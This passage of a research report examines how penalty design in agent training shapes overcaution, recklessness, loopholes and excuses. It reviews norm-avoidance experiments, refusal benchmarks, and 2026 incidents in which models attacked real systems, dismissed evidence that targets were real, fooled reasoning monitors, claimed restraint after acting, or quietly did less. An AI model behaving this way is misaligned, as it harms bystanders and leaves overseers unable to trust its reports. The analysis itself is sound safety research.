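A model that did nothing would score 100% in the first column and zero in the second. GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly less careful than GPT-5.5, but it was just as likely to complete the task without overwriting data. About half of each model's careful attempts failed to complete the task. These failures aren't necessarily due to overcaution, because OpenAI chose challenging tasks and doesn't separate attempts where the model stopped early from those where it tried and failed.

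Conduct rules can also miss accidents that the trainer didn't foresee. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In the most common case, the model tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, in order to use a temporary folder, and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. A reward for preserving a user's edits would not necessarily prevent this, but a strict penalty for lost data would apply to any such deletion during training.

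Sottiaux called it an honest mistake, but a fault-based penalty could still apply. Under Hand's formula, an honest mistake is negligent if a sufficiently easy precaution would have prevented it, and checking which directory a command will delete takes almost no effort.

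## Whether agents learn to create exceptions and excuses

Most standards of care have exceptions, and an agent trained with a fault-based penalty may learn to create the conditions for them. For example, a trainer might let an agent delete folders without checking who owns them when a disk is about to fill up and crash every program on the server. The agent could then let the disk fill up to avoid having to check.

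### Exceptions an agent brings about

In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Benoît Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for following the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose, for instance by deliberately triggering an exception. People do this too. Dog adoptions rose worldwide during the Covid-19 lockdowns, partly because owning a dog gave people a permitted reason to go outside.

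In one of Alcaraz's examples, an agent playing a version of Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, although eating them earns extra points. The one exception is that it may eat an orange ghost next to it to protect itself. The agent can therefore raise its score by seeking out orange ghosts. Alcaraz presents this as an incentive the rules create, not as something an agent learned to do.

A simulated taxi in the same thesis did learn something similar. It had to collect a passenger and drive to a building on a small grid. The rules forbade it to drive fast unless it was late, and it counted as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. After two million training steps, the taxi broke no rules, but it waited until evening to collect its passenger. Driving fast halved the penalty for each step, which saved it 4.5 points out of a total reward of 140.5.

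The taxi waited because its reward did not penalize time until it had a passenger. In another version, every step lost it up to one point from the start, so waiting for the evening would have lost more points than it saved. A trainer can therefore remove some of these incentives by penalizing delay, without changing the rule or its exception.

The taxi's speed limit was a conduct rule, but a fault-based penalty should create the same incentive if the standard of care has exceptions, because an exception reduces the penalty for carelessness. Under a strict penalty, being late would not help the taxi, because it would be penalized for any accident regardless of the time.

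*Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning* (Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods for teaching agents to follow norms often also teach them to create exceptions and excuses. But documented cases are rare, and according to Alcaraz's thesis, researchers have mostly failed to detect this behavior.

### Six test cases

Some uses of an exception are legitimate. Alcaraz accepts an agent's use of one in two situations:

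- Something other than the agent created the exception, and the agent cannot reach its goal while following the rule.
- The exception arose while the agent was lawfully pursuing another goal, which it could not have reached lawfully without creating the exception.

As written, Alcaraz's formal definition requires both conditions at once, which would rule out almost every use of an exception. In the thesis's test cases, either condition is enough.

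Alcaraz proposes three remedies. Each gives the agent a ranked list of aims, and the agent satisfies each aim as far as it can before considering the next.

- **Lex** ranks avoiding violations first, then not relying on exceptions the agent created, then reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims just before reward. The agent should reach its goals, and it should follow the rule where it can, even if someone else has created an exception.
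- **Lex-O** uses the same ranking as Lex-C but lets the agent rely on an exception it created while lawfully pursuing another goal.

The table shows which remedies led to the desired behavior in each of six small simulated worlds.

| Situation | Desired behavior | Successful remedies |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the road, so a car may drive on the pavement. There is no other route. | Drive on the pavement | All three |
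| An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route. | Take the longer route | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| An agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less energy than it needs from a shared pool. It can take too little on purpose, then buy cheap energy to store. | Take the full amount and buy nothing | All three |
| The energy agent can take less in order to share with its neighbours, which is also one of its goals. | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
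| A tram may speed only when it is late. It can wait at a stop to pick up more passengers, then speed. | Leave on time | All three |
| The tram is at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is also one of its goals. | Wait, then obey the speed limit and spend less time at the next stop | All three |

Lex therefore succeeded in four cases, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. An agent that only maximized reward succeeded in one, but it is a poor comparison because it ignored the rules, and in three cases it broke one. A better comparison would be an agent that obeyed the rules but could create exceptions, as the taxi could.

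The worlds have only a few states and no randomness. Lex-O's perfect score shows that the method does what Alcaraz designed it to do, but not that it would work on a real server.

Lex-O also doesn't account for why an agent pursued its other goal. If sharing energy gives the agent access to cheap purchases, it may share for that reason alone. An agent with a goal of making backups could fill the disk with them and then delete other folders unchecked. Alcaraz suggests that anyone who disagrees with the desired behavior in the sharing case could use Lex-C instead.

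All three remedies rank avoiding violations above everything else, which can cause inaction. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) points out that some risk of violation is often unavoidable, so an agent with this ranking may ignore its main task just to reduce that risk slightly. The paper proposes a looser ranking, in which a large improvement on a less important rule can outweigh a slight loss on a more important one.

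Alcaraz also considers letting the agent commit some violations. In one test, a taxi that was allowed a single violation used it to take a shortcut across the pavement. A trainer who allows some violations to prevent inaction should expect the agent to use this allowance whenever it benefits from doing so.

### Deciding who created the exception

The remedies work only if the trainer can tell whether the agent created an exception. Alcaraz's test uses a learned estimate of how likely the exception is to arise after each action, assuming the agent does its best to prevent it from then on. The agent is responsible if another available action would have made the exception less likely.

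Suppose the clean-up agent can either delete its own temporary files now or wait. The disk has a 10% chance of filling up if the agent deletes them and a 60% chance if it waits. If it waits and the disk fills up, the agent is responsible, and any unchecked deletion counts against it under Lex. If the disk was already full when the agent started, the agent did not affect whether the exception arose, so it may rely on the exception. The test does not depend on the agent's explanation of why it acted.

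However, the test has no threshold. An agent that raised the chance of an exception from 10% to 10.1% would count as just as responsible as one that raised it to 60%. In a world with any randomness, most actions change the probability a little, and learned estimates contain errors. The agent could then seem responsible for nearly every exception, including real emergencies. The trainer would have to decide how large a difference matters.

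The test also compares the agent's choice with the best available action, not with a reasonable one. Suppose the agent could block another firm's upload and reduce the chance of a full disk to 5%. If it didn't, it would count as responsible for the emergency even if it had deleted its temporary files immediately. Like the agent that took sushi off the conveyor belt, it would have a reason to interfere with other people's work. The trainer could instead compare its choice with what a careful agent would have done, but that requires another standard of care.

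Alcaraz notes that agents could also create exceptions for one another. If one agent filled the disk and a second deleted the folders, the second would not be responsible under the test. A trainer could close this gap by judging the agents as a team, but an innocent agent would then share the penalty for what another did.

### Penalties that cover too little

An agent doesn't need an exception if the penalty misses some of the behavior the trainer wants to prevent. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) simulated an agent that delivers packages across a narrow bridge, where it can knock people into dangerous water. Dargasz trained a neural network to recognize moves that would push someone off, and the agent used it to block those moves. A separate program, standing in for a human judge, treated any movement on an occupied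 bridge as a breach of duty.

The agent still walked onto the occupied bridge, because the penalty applied only to pushing someone off. It stopped only when its next step would have collided with another person. The agent did what its training rewarded, so this was not a trick. Whether the penalty was too narrow depends on how dangerous it is to walk close to people. In the simulation, a step either caused a collision or was harmless, but on a real bridge someone might stumble or step backwards.

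The experiment also shows how an exception can weaken an agent's reason to avoid harm. The agent's duty to rescue people from the water overrode its duty not to push anyone. In 1,000 test runs, it pushed someone off the bridge 44 times, always when it also had someone to rescue.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on a single combined score that penalized every push, whatever the reason. That agent pushed nobody and made a rescue in all 874 runs in which someone fell in. When someone blocked its way, it waited for them to move and still reached the water in time. Because no push was exempt from the penalty, it had a reason to find a way to rescue people without pushing anyone. This resembles a comparison between a strict penalty and a fault-based one, but the agents also differed in design. The second agent had learned where people would fall in and went there beforehand, which could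 explain part of its success.

Rewards for good behavior can create similar problems. Dargasz chose not to reward each rescue because the agent would probably have learned to push people in in order to rescue them. Neufeld and colleagues describe a method that rewarded agents for complying with a rule even when the rule did not apply, which could lead an agent to prolong its run to collect more rewards. A trainer who rewards ownership checks should therefore reward only those the job needs.

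In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) found a clearer loophole. They trained simulated cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and penalized a car for crossing a stop line on red. Each line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so a car could pass the red light without a penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane.

The researchers tested the cars in the CARLA simulator and inspected 110 red-light violations. About 16% involved this detour, which probably made driving more dangerous than crossing the line would have. The other 84% occurred because CARLA counts a violation if the car has crossed the line but has not fully entered the intersection when the light turns red, while the training simulator's penalty did not.

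Testing with a different measure from the one used in training helped reveal the loophole. Sisask and colleagues suggest closing it with an additional penalty for driving through an intersection on red. They also note that Gigaflow had very few red-light violations, although as far as they know it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. So an agent will not necessarily find every loophole.

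The bridge penalty applied to harm and the red-light penalty to conduct. Neither was fault-based, so any kind of penalty can be too narrow. A fault-based penalty depends on measures of both harm and care, and an agent can exploit a gap in either.

### Excuses in words

Alcaraz assumes that agents cannot lie about their intentions. That is reasonable for a taxi on a grid, which cannot explain itself, but language models can give reasons for what they do.

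*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) found that models can use an ambiguous instruction to serve their own goals. In one example, a model with the goal of keeping as many gold rings as possible interprets a request so that it can comply and still keep them. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) found that models trained toward one aim and then told to follow a conflicting one wrote justifications that played down harm.

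These results suggest that a model could learn to make excuses if its score depended on its own account of how careful it had been, but they don't show that a fault-based penalty teaches a model to do this.

Courts have long dealt with excuses. In the 1837 English case *Vaughan v. Menlove*, a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him that it might catch fire, but he said he would chance it. The hay caught fire and burned down the cottages. His lawyers argued that he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a prudent person.

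The lawyers wanted a subjective standard, which would judge the man by his own beliefs and abilities, but the court applied an objective one, based on what a reasonable person in his position would have known and done. Under this standard, nobody gains by staying ignorant of a danger that a reasonable person would have discovered, or by pretending not to know about it.

A trainer can apply the same principle to an agent. Some deployed models have believed that real systems were simulations. If an agent deletes a folder because it believes this about a server, the trainer can ignore the belief and examine the evidence the agent had. In a simulated server, the trainer knows who owns each folder and which records the agent could have read, so a program can check whether the agent opened the ownership record before deleting the folder and whether the record named another firm.

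This works well for simple precautions, but others are hard to define. Sisask and colleagues have not found a general method to determine whether a car yielded at a stop line, although human drivers judge this every day. An agent can also influence the available evidence. If it chooses an ownership check that always reports the folder as abandoned, the log will show that it ran a check and had no reason for concern. The standard must therefore cover the choice of check.

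An objective standard can also be higher than the agent is able to meet. If an agent cannot yet understand ownership records, its best efforts will still fall short. It will be penalized for every harm, as it would be under a strict penalty, and may learn to decline jobs that depend on those records. That may be the right result for now, since an agent that can't tell who owns a folder probably should not delete it. The trainer should still make sure the agent tries these jobs again once it has learned to read the records.

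### Learned judges of care

For open-ended work, a trainer might use a language model to judge how careful the agent was. If the judge reads the agent's explanations, excuses can affect the score again, even if the trainer has told the judge to apply an objective standard. Excuses that work earn higher rewards, so training makes similar ones more common. The earlier calculation of when an excuse is worthwhile assumed a fixed chance of success. Here that chance could rise during training because the agent, unlike most defendants in court, may make thousands of attempts in front of the same judge.

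The trainer may also find it hard to notice that the judge is accepting bad excuses. In Li and Shi's experiment, false accusations were easy to detect because task success collapsed. If a judge wrongly cleared the agent, task success would not collapse in this way, since the agent could keep finishing its jobs while skipping the checks.

As a precaution, trainers can show the judge only the agent's commands and their results. If the agent says the user approved a deletion, the trainer can look for the approval in the record instead of trusting the agent. People should also review some of the runs that the judge cleared, especially those in which a bystander lost something. A fixed program can have loopholes too, as the stop lines did, but people can read and correct its rules, while a learned judge's weaknesses are harder to find by inspection.

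### Hiding harm under a strict penalty

By the earlier calculations, a strict penalty makes excuses about care worthless but gives even a careful agent a reason to hide harm. There is little direct evidence that agents learn to hide harm. The closest example in this report is the cars that drove around the stop line, because they broke the rule where the trainer wasn't measuring. A strict penalty could have a similar gap if it counted only losses on the server the agent was cleaning. The agent could then move files to another server until that server failed.

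Trainers can also miss harm by measuring it too late. When Dargasz's agent pushed someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue, it pulled that person out first because they were closest. A trainer who counted only the people still in the water at the end of the run would have recorded no harm. Dargasz avoided this by recording each push when it happened.

A trainer can often check independently whether an agent caused harm more easily than whether it took care. Harm to a bystander often leaves evidence that the agent does not control, such as a complaint or the owner's backup, while evidence of care is mostly in the agent's own log. This advantage disappears when victims do not know they were harmed, for example when an agent copies private data to a place where strangers can read it. For such harms, penalizing the copying itself may be more reliable than either harm-based rule.

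## Tests and incidents of deployed agents

Developers rarely publish the full reward function used to train a released agent, so outsiders usually have to study its behavior. To detect overcaution, they need tests that include tasks the agent should complete.

### Testing when an agent should stop

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ by one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. In one pair, a user asks an agent to confirm that a legal document is the approved 2024 version and then summarize it. In the altered task, the file is labeled 2024 but the registry lists 2025, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

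An agent passes a pair only if it carries out the normal task and either refuses the altered one or asks for clarification. An agent that always acts, always refuses or always asks for clarification therefore scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts on each task with probability p passes a pair with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

| Model | Normal tasks passed | Altered tasks passed | Pairs passed |
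|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Most of the models acted too readily. Opus 4.7 was the only one that did better on the altered tasks than on the normal ones. It passed fewer normal tasks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could be a sign of overcaution, but the score doesn't distinguish needless refusals from failed attempts. The score can also miss cases where an agent did only part of the job, because Liu and colleagues only checked whether it took the essential actions. The test predates models such as Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

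On tasks where the problem came to light only during the work, 74% of the agents' failures to stop happened after the evidence had appeared in the output of one of their own commands. These failures are careless by Hand's standard, because considering information the agent already has takes almost no effort.

Three models tried to send a $5 million bank transfer that they should have withheld. The transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Since nobody lost anything, only a penalty for the conduct itself would apply.

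In 2.6% of the altered tasks, the agent took the action and then told the user it had held back. A trainer who judged care from the agent's final message would have rewarded the agent. Some of these agents may not have been trying to deceive, because they acted first and noticed the problem afterwards. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

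### Caution that depends on the conversation

An agent's caution can change a lot without further training. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, gave seven open models 400 harmful requests, such as to commit fraud or violate someone's privacy. The models received each request either at the start of a conversation or after completing up to 20 ordinary tasks. Llama-3.1-8B acted safely 5.7% of the time at the start and 57.8% after 20 tasks. The other six models improved by 9 to 38 percentage points.

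The ordinary tasks had nothing to do with safety. Sun and colleagues suggest that these tasks put the model in the role of an agent, which makes it more careful. Whether or not they are right, the model's parameters were the same throughout, so its training penalties cannot explain the difference between the two results.

Sun and colleagues also filled the conversation with harmful requests and short refusals they had written themselves. They then gave the models legitimate tasks and measured how often the models refused.

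| Model | No examples | 5 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.4% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. The refusals raised safety on the original harmful requests to between 90% and 99%, but on a different safety test they lowered it for Qwen3-30B from 63% to 22%. A history of refusals can therefore make an agent less useful without reliably making it safer.

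Agents can also fail to act for reasons unrelated to refusal or penalties. In another version, Sun and colleagues kept the ordinary tasks but replaced the agent's work on them with a short, agreeable reply such as "Sure, I can help." Qwen3-4B's accuracy on tasks that required several commands fell from 66% to 53%. Sun and colleagues believe the model learned from the conversation that it could answer a request without doing anything.

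Training examples of refusals had a much larger effect. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful requests with ordinary agent work. Its safety rate at the start of a conversation rose from 44.1% to 91.4%, but its accuracy on multi-step tasks fell from 64% to 17% because it largely stopped running commands. The data's creators had reported little loss of ability, but they had used easier tasks. Refusal training most resembles a conduct penalty, so this result doesn't show what a penalty for harm would do.

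### How Claude's constitution weighs harm

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and used in training, explains how Claude should behave and why. According to the constitution, Claude should consider how likely an action is to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how much Claude itself would contribute to it. Claude should also consider what is lost by not helping, so refusing is not automatically the safe choice.

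This is close to Hand's formula for negligence. One precaution an agent can take is to decline the task, and the burden of declining is the value of the work left undone. The constitution adds the agent's share of responsibility, which Hand's formula leaves out. Under both, the judgment depends on what the agent could have known beforehand, so a careful deletion can be reasonable even if it causes harm.

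The fault-based rule is therefore the closest of the three penalty rules to the constitution. But the constitution also contains firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases, and these are more like conduct penalties. It does not specify how training runs are scored, so a grader could follow its reasoning when judging a decision and still lower the score whenever the decision turned out badly.

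An agent that weighed severity in this way should hesitate more before changing something than before writing a report. *AgentAbstain* found almost no difference across its 17 models, which refused or asked for clarification in 63% of the altered tasks that involved changing something and 62% of those that only required information. Errors in a report can matter too, so the two kinds of task may not have differed much in severity.

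### Agents that dismissed evidence of real harm

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security exercises. Each model had to find a secret belonging to a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic found two recurring problems. The models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. They were also willing to cause harm to finish the task, which Anthropic calls recklessness.

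The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the output of each command from that run, without the surrounding context, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such a sign only three times, in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with stronger evidence that the systems were real. At one decision point, this evidence raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as before. It gave up its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

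The other models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it had the same name as the fictional target. It almost never questioned this assumption. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its mistake was ordinary carelessness, because a simple check could have prevented the harm.

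An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Anthropic reran this case with an added instruction that told the model it could end the task without penalty, by giving a valid reason, if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. The model then gave up in every replay within four turns of discovering that its original target had shut down. In replays that started later, when it had begun to wonder whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns 40% of the time.

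This experiment comes closest to testing how a penalty affects recklessness, although the penalty was for stopping, not for causing harm. An agent that expects to lose reward by giving up has a reason to keep looking for a target and to believe that the target is a legitimate one. But the instruction both provided a way to stop and promised that stopping would carry no penalty, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. A promise in an instruction is also different from a reward in training.

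### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organization, ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs.

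In the most severe case, Mythos 5 tried to attack a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the incident caused no real-world harm. A penalty for actual harm would not have applied to this attempt, whether it covered all harms or only negligent ones. To discourage such an attempt, a trainer would need to penalize the conduct itself or its expected harm.

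Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed that run in a simulation, starting just before the attack. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm someone. It still attacked in every replay, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

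This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan. The incidents were different, but the position of the information may also matter. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder about which systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue. The model could be more likely to override a warning inside a long summary than one it has just received.

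Mythos 5 often justified its actions by writing that the maintainer was simulated. In one case, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument like this one, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If these had been random mistakes, some should have supported the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

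Arguing that the victims are not real fits the definition of excuse-seeking, because harm to a simulated person would not count. But the models often attacked without making any such argument. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that continued the attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. "Reckless" better describes an agent that never considers whether it might hurt someone. Neither investigation shows that Mythos 5 makes excuses because it once avoided a penalty by making them.

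Excuses can still mislead a monitor, even if the agent did not learn them for that purpose. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in Anthropic's exercises because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. A trainer who used a similar monitor to judge care under a fault-based penalty would not have penalized the model. Monitors that check actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior.

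Järviniemi and colleagues compared seven models and found similar behavior in six, which frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they acknowledged that doing so would harm real people. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which may have held back partly because it suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment. It is unclear how it would behave without that suspicion.

Anthropic also searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found examples in reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the rewards did not directly encourage them. Adding more alignment-focused training environments reduced the problem, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Järviniemi and colleagues considered whether alignment training carries over poorly from direct questions to long tasks, but note that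 testing this would require detailed information about the training process.

### Work quietly left undone

Agents sometimes stop without telling the user. Liu and colleagues found that in 17.8% of the altered tasks, the agent withheld the action but neither refused nor asked for clarification. Kimi K2.5 did so in 37.6%. Withholding the action was right in these tasks, so these cases are not examples of reduced scope, but an agent that stopped silently during a normal task would leave its user just as uninformed.

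A tester could check for reduced scope by giving an agent equally difficult tasks and changing only how the instructions describe the work's purpose. If the agent consistently did less under one description, lack of ability would be an unlikely explanation.

Even then, the tester could not tell which penalty was responsible. A strict penalty could have this effect, since an agent can reduce its expected harm by doing less of a dangerous task. A penalty for refusing could also have this effect, since an agent that has learned some reluctance to do the work may do better by accepting the task and making little progress than by openly declining.

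A developer who counted only open refusals would miss such behavior and could wrongly conclude that the agent was not overcautious.

### Responsibility in teams of agents

In the four incidents Anthropic assessed in September, Claude worked alone. When several agents share a job, each may leave the precautions to the others. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people.

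A badly designed penalty could encourage agents to skip checks. In the server example, ownership checks lowered the agent's reward by 2 and reduced the expected harm from 8 to 3. With a penalty weight of 1, a single agent under a strict penalty gains a net 3 by running them. Suppose instead that three agents share the penalty equally, but only the agent that runs the checks loses the 2. That agent reduces its own expected penalty by only about 1.7, so none of them has a reason to check.

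A fault-based penalty would work slightly better. If each agent's care is judged separately, an agent that runs the checks avoids its entire share of the 8 units of harm. In a team of three, that share is about 2.7, which is more than the burden of checking. In a team of five it is only 1.6, so the agents would stop checking under this rule too. Naming a safety lead and penalizing that agent for the whole team's harm would restore the incentive to check under either rule.

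Passing a problem to a colleague can be excuse-seeking if it also shifts the blame. But it can be sensible, for example when the colleague knows more about the system. To tell the two apart, a trainer would have to check whether anyone dealt with the problem.

### Why behavior does not reveal the penalty

Strict and fault-based penalties differ only when an agent causes harm despite taking proper care. In Anthropic's incidents, the models ignored available evidence or skipped easy checks. Both rules would penalize those actions, so the incidents don't show which rule was used in training. The models' recklessness suggests that training didn't penalize such conduct, penalized it too weakly, or penalized it in a way that didn't carry over to these situations.

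The training that mattered most may also have had no bystanders. If a model practiced on simulated networks, it could have attacked anything it could reach without hurting anyone, so neither a strict nor a fault-based penalty for harm would ever have applied.

Suppose an investigator initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have been trained under either rule. If careless attacks are equally common under both, seeing one leaves the odds unchanged. A needless refusal is more informative. If such refusals were twice as common under the rule that penalizes all harms, seeing one would move the odds to two to one in favor of that rule. But the investigator would first have to rule out that the refusal came from refusal training, earlier refusals in the conversation or the model treating the situation as a test.

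Incident reports also overrepresent recklessness compared with inaction. An attack on a real company prompts an investigation, while an agent that declines to delete unneeded files usually just annoys the user and leaves the disk full. Published incidents would therefore be mostly reckless actions even if inaction were far more common.
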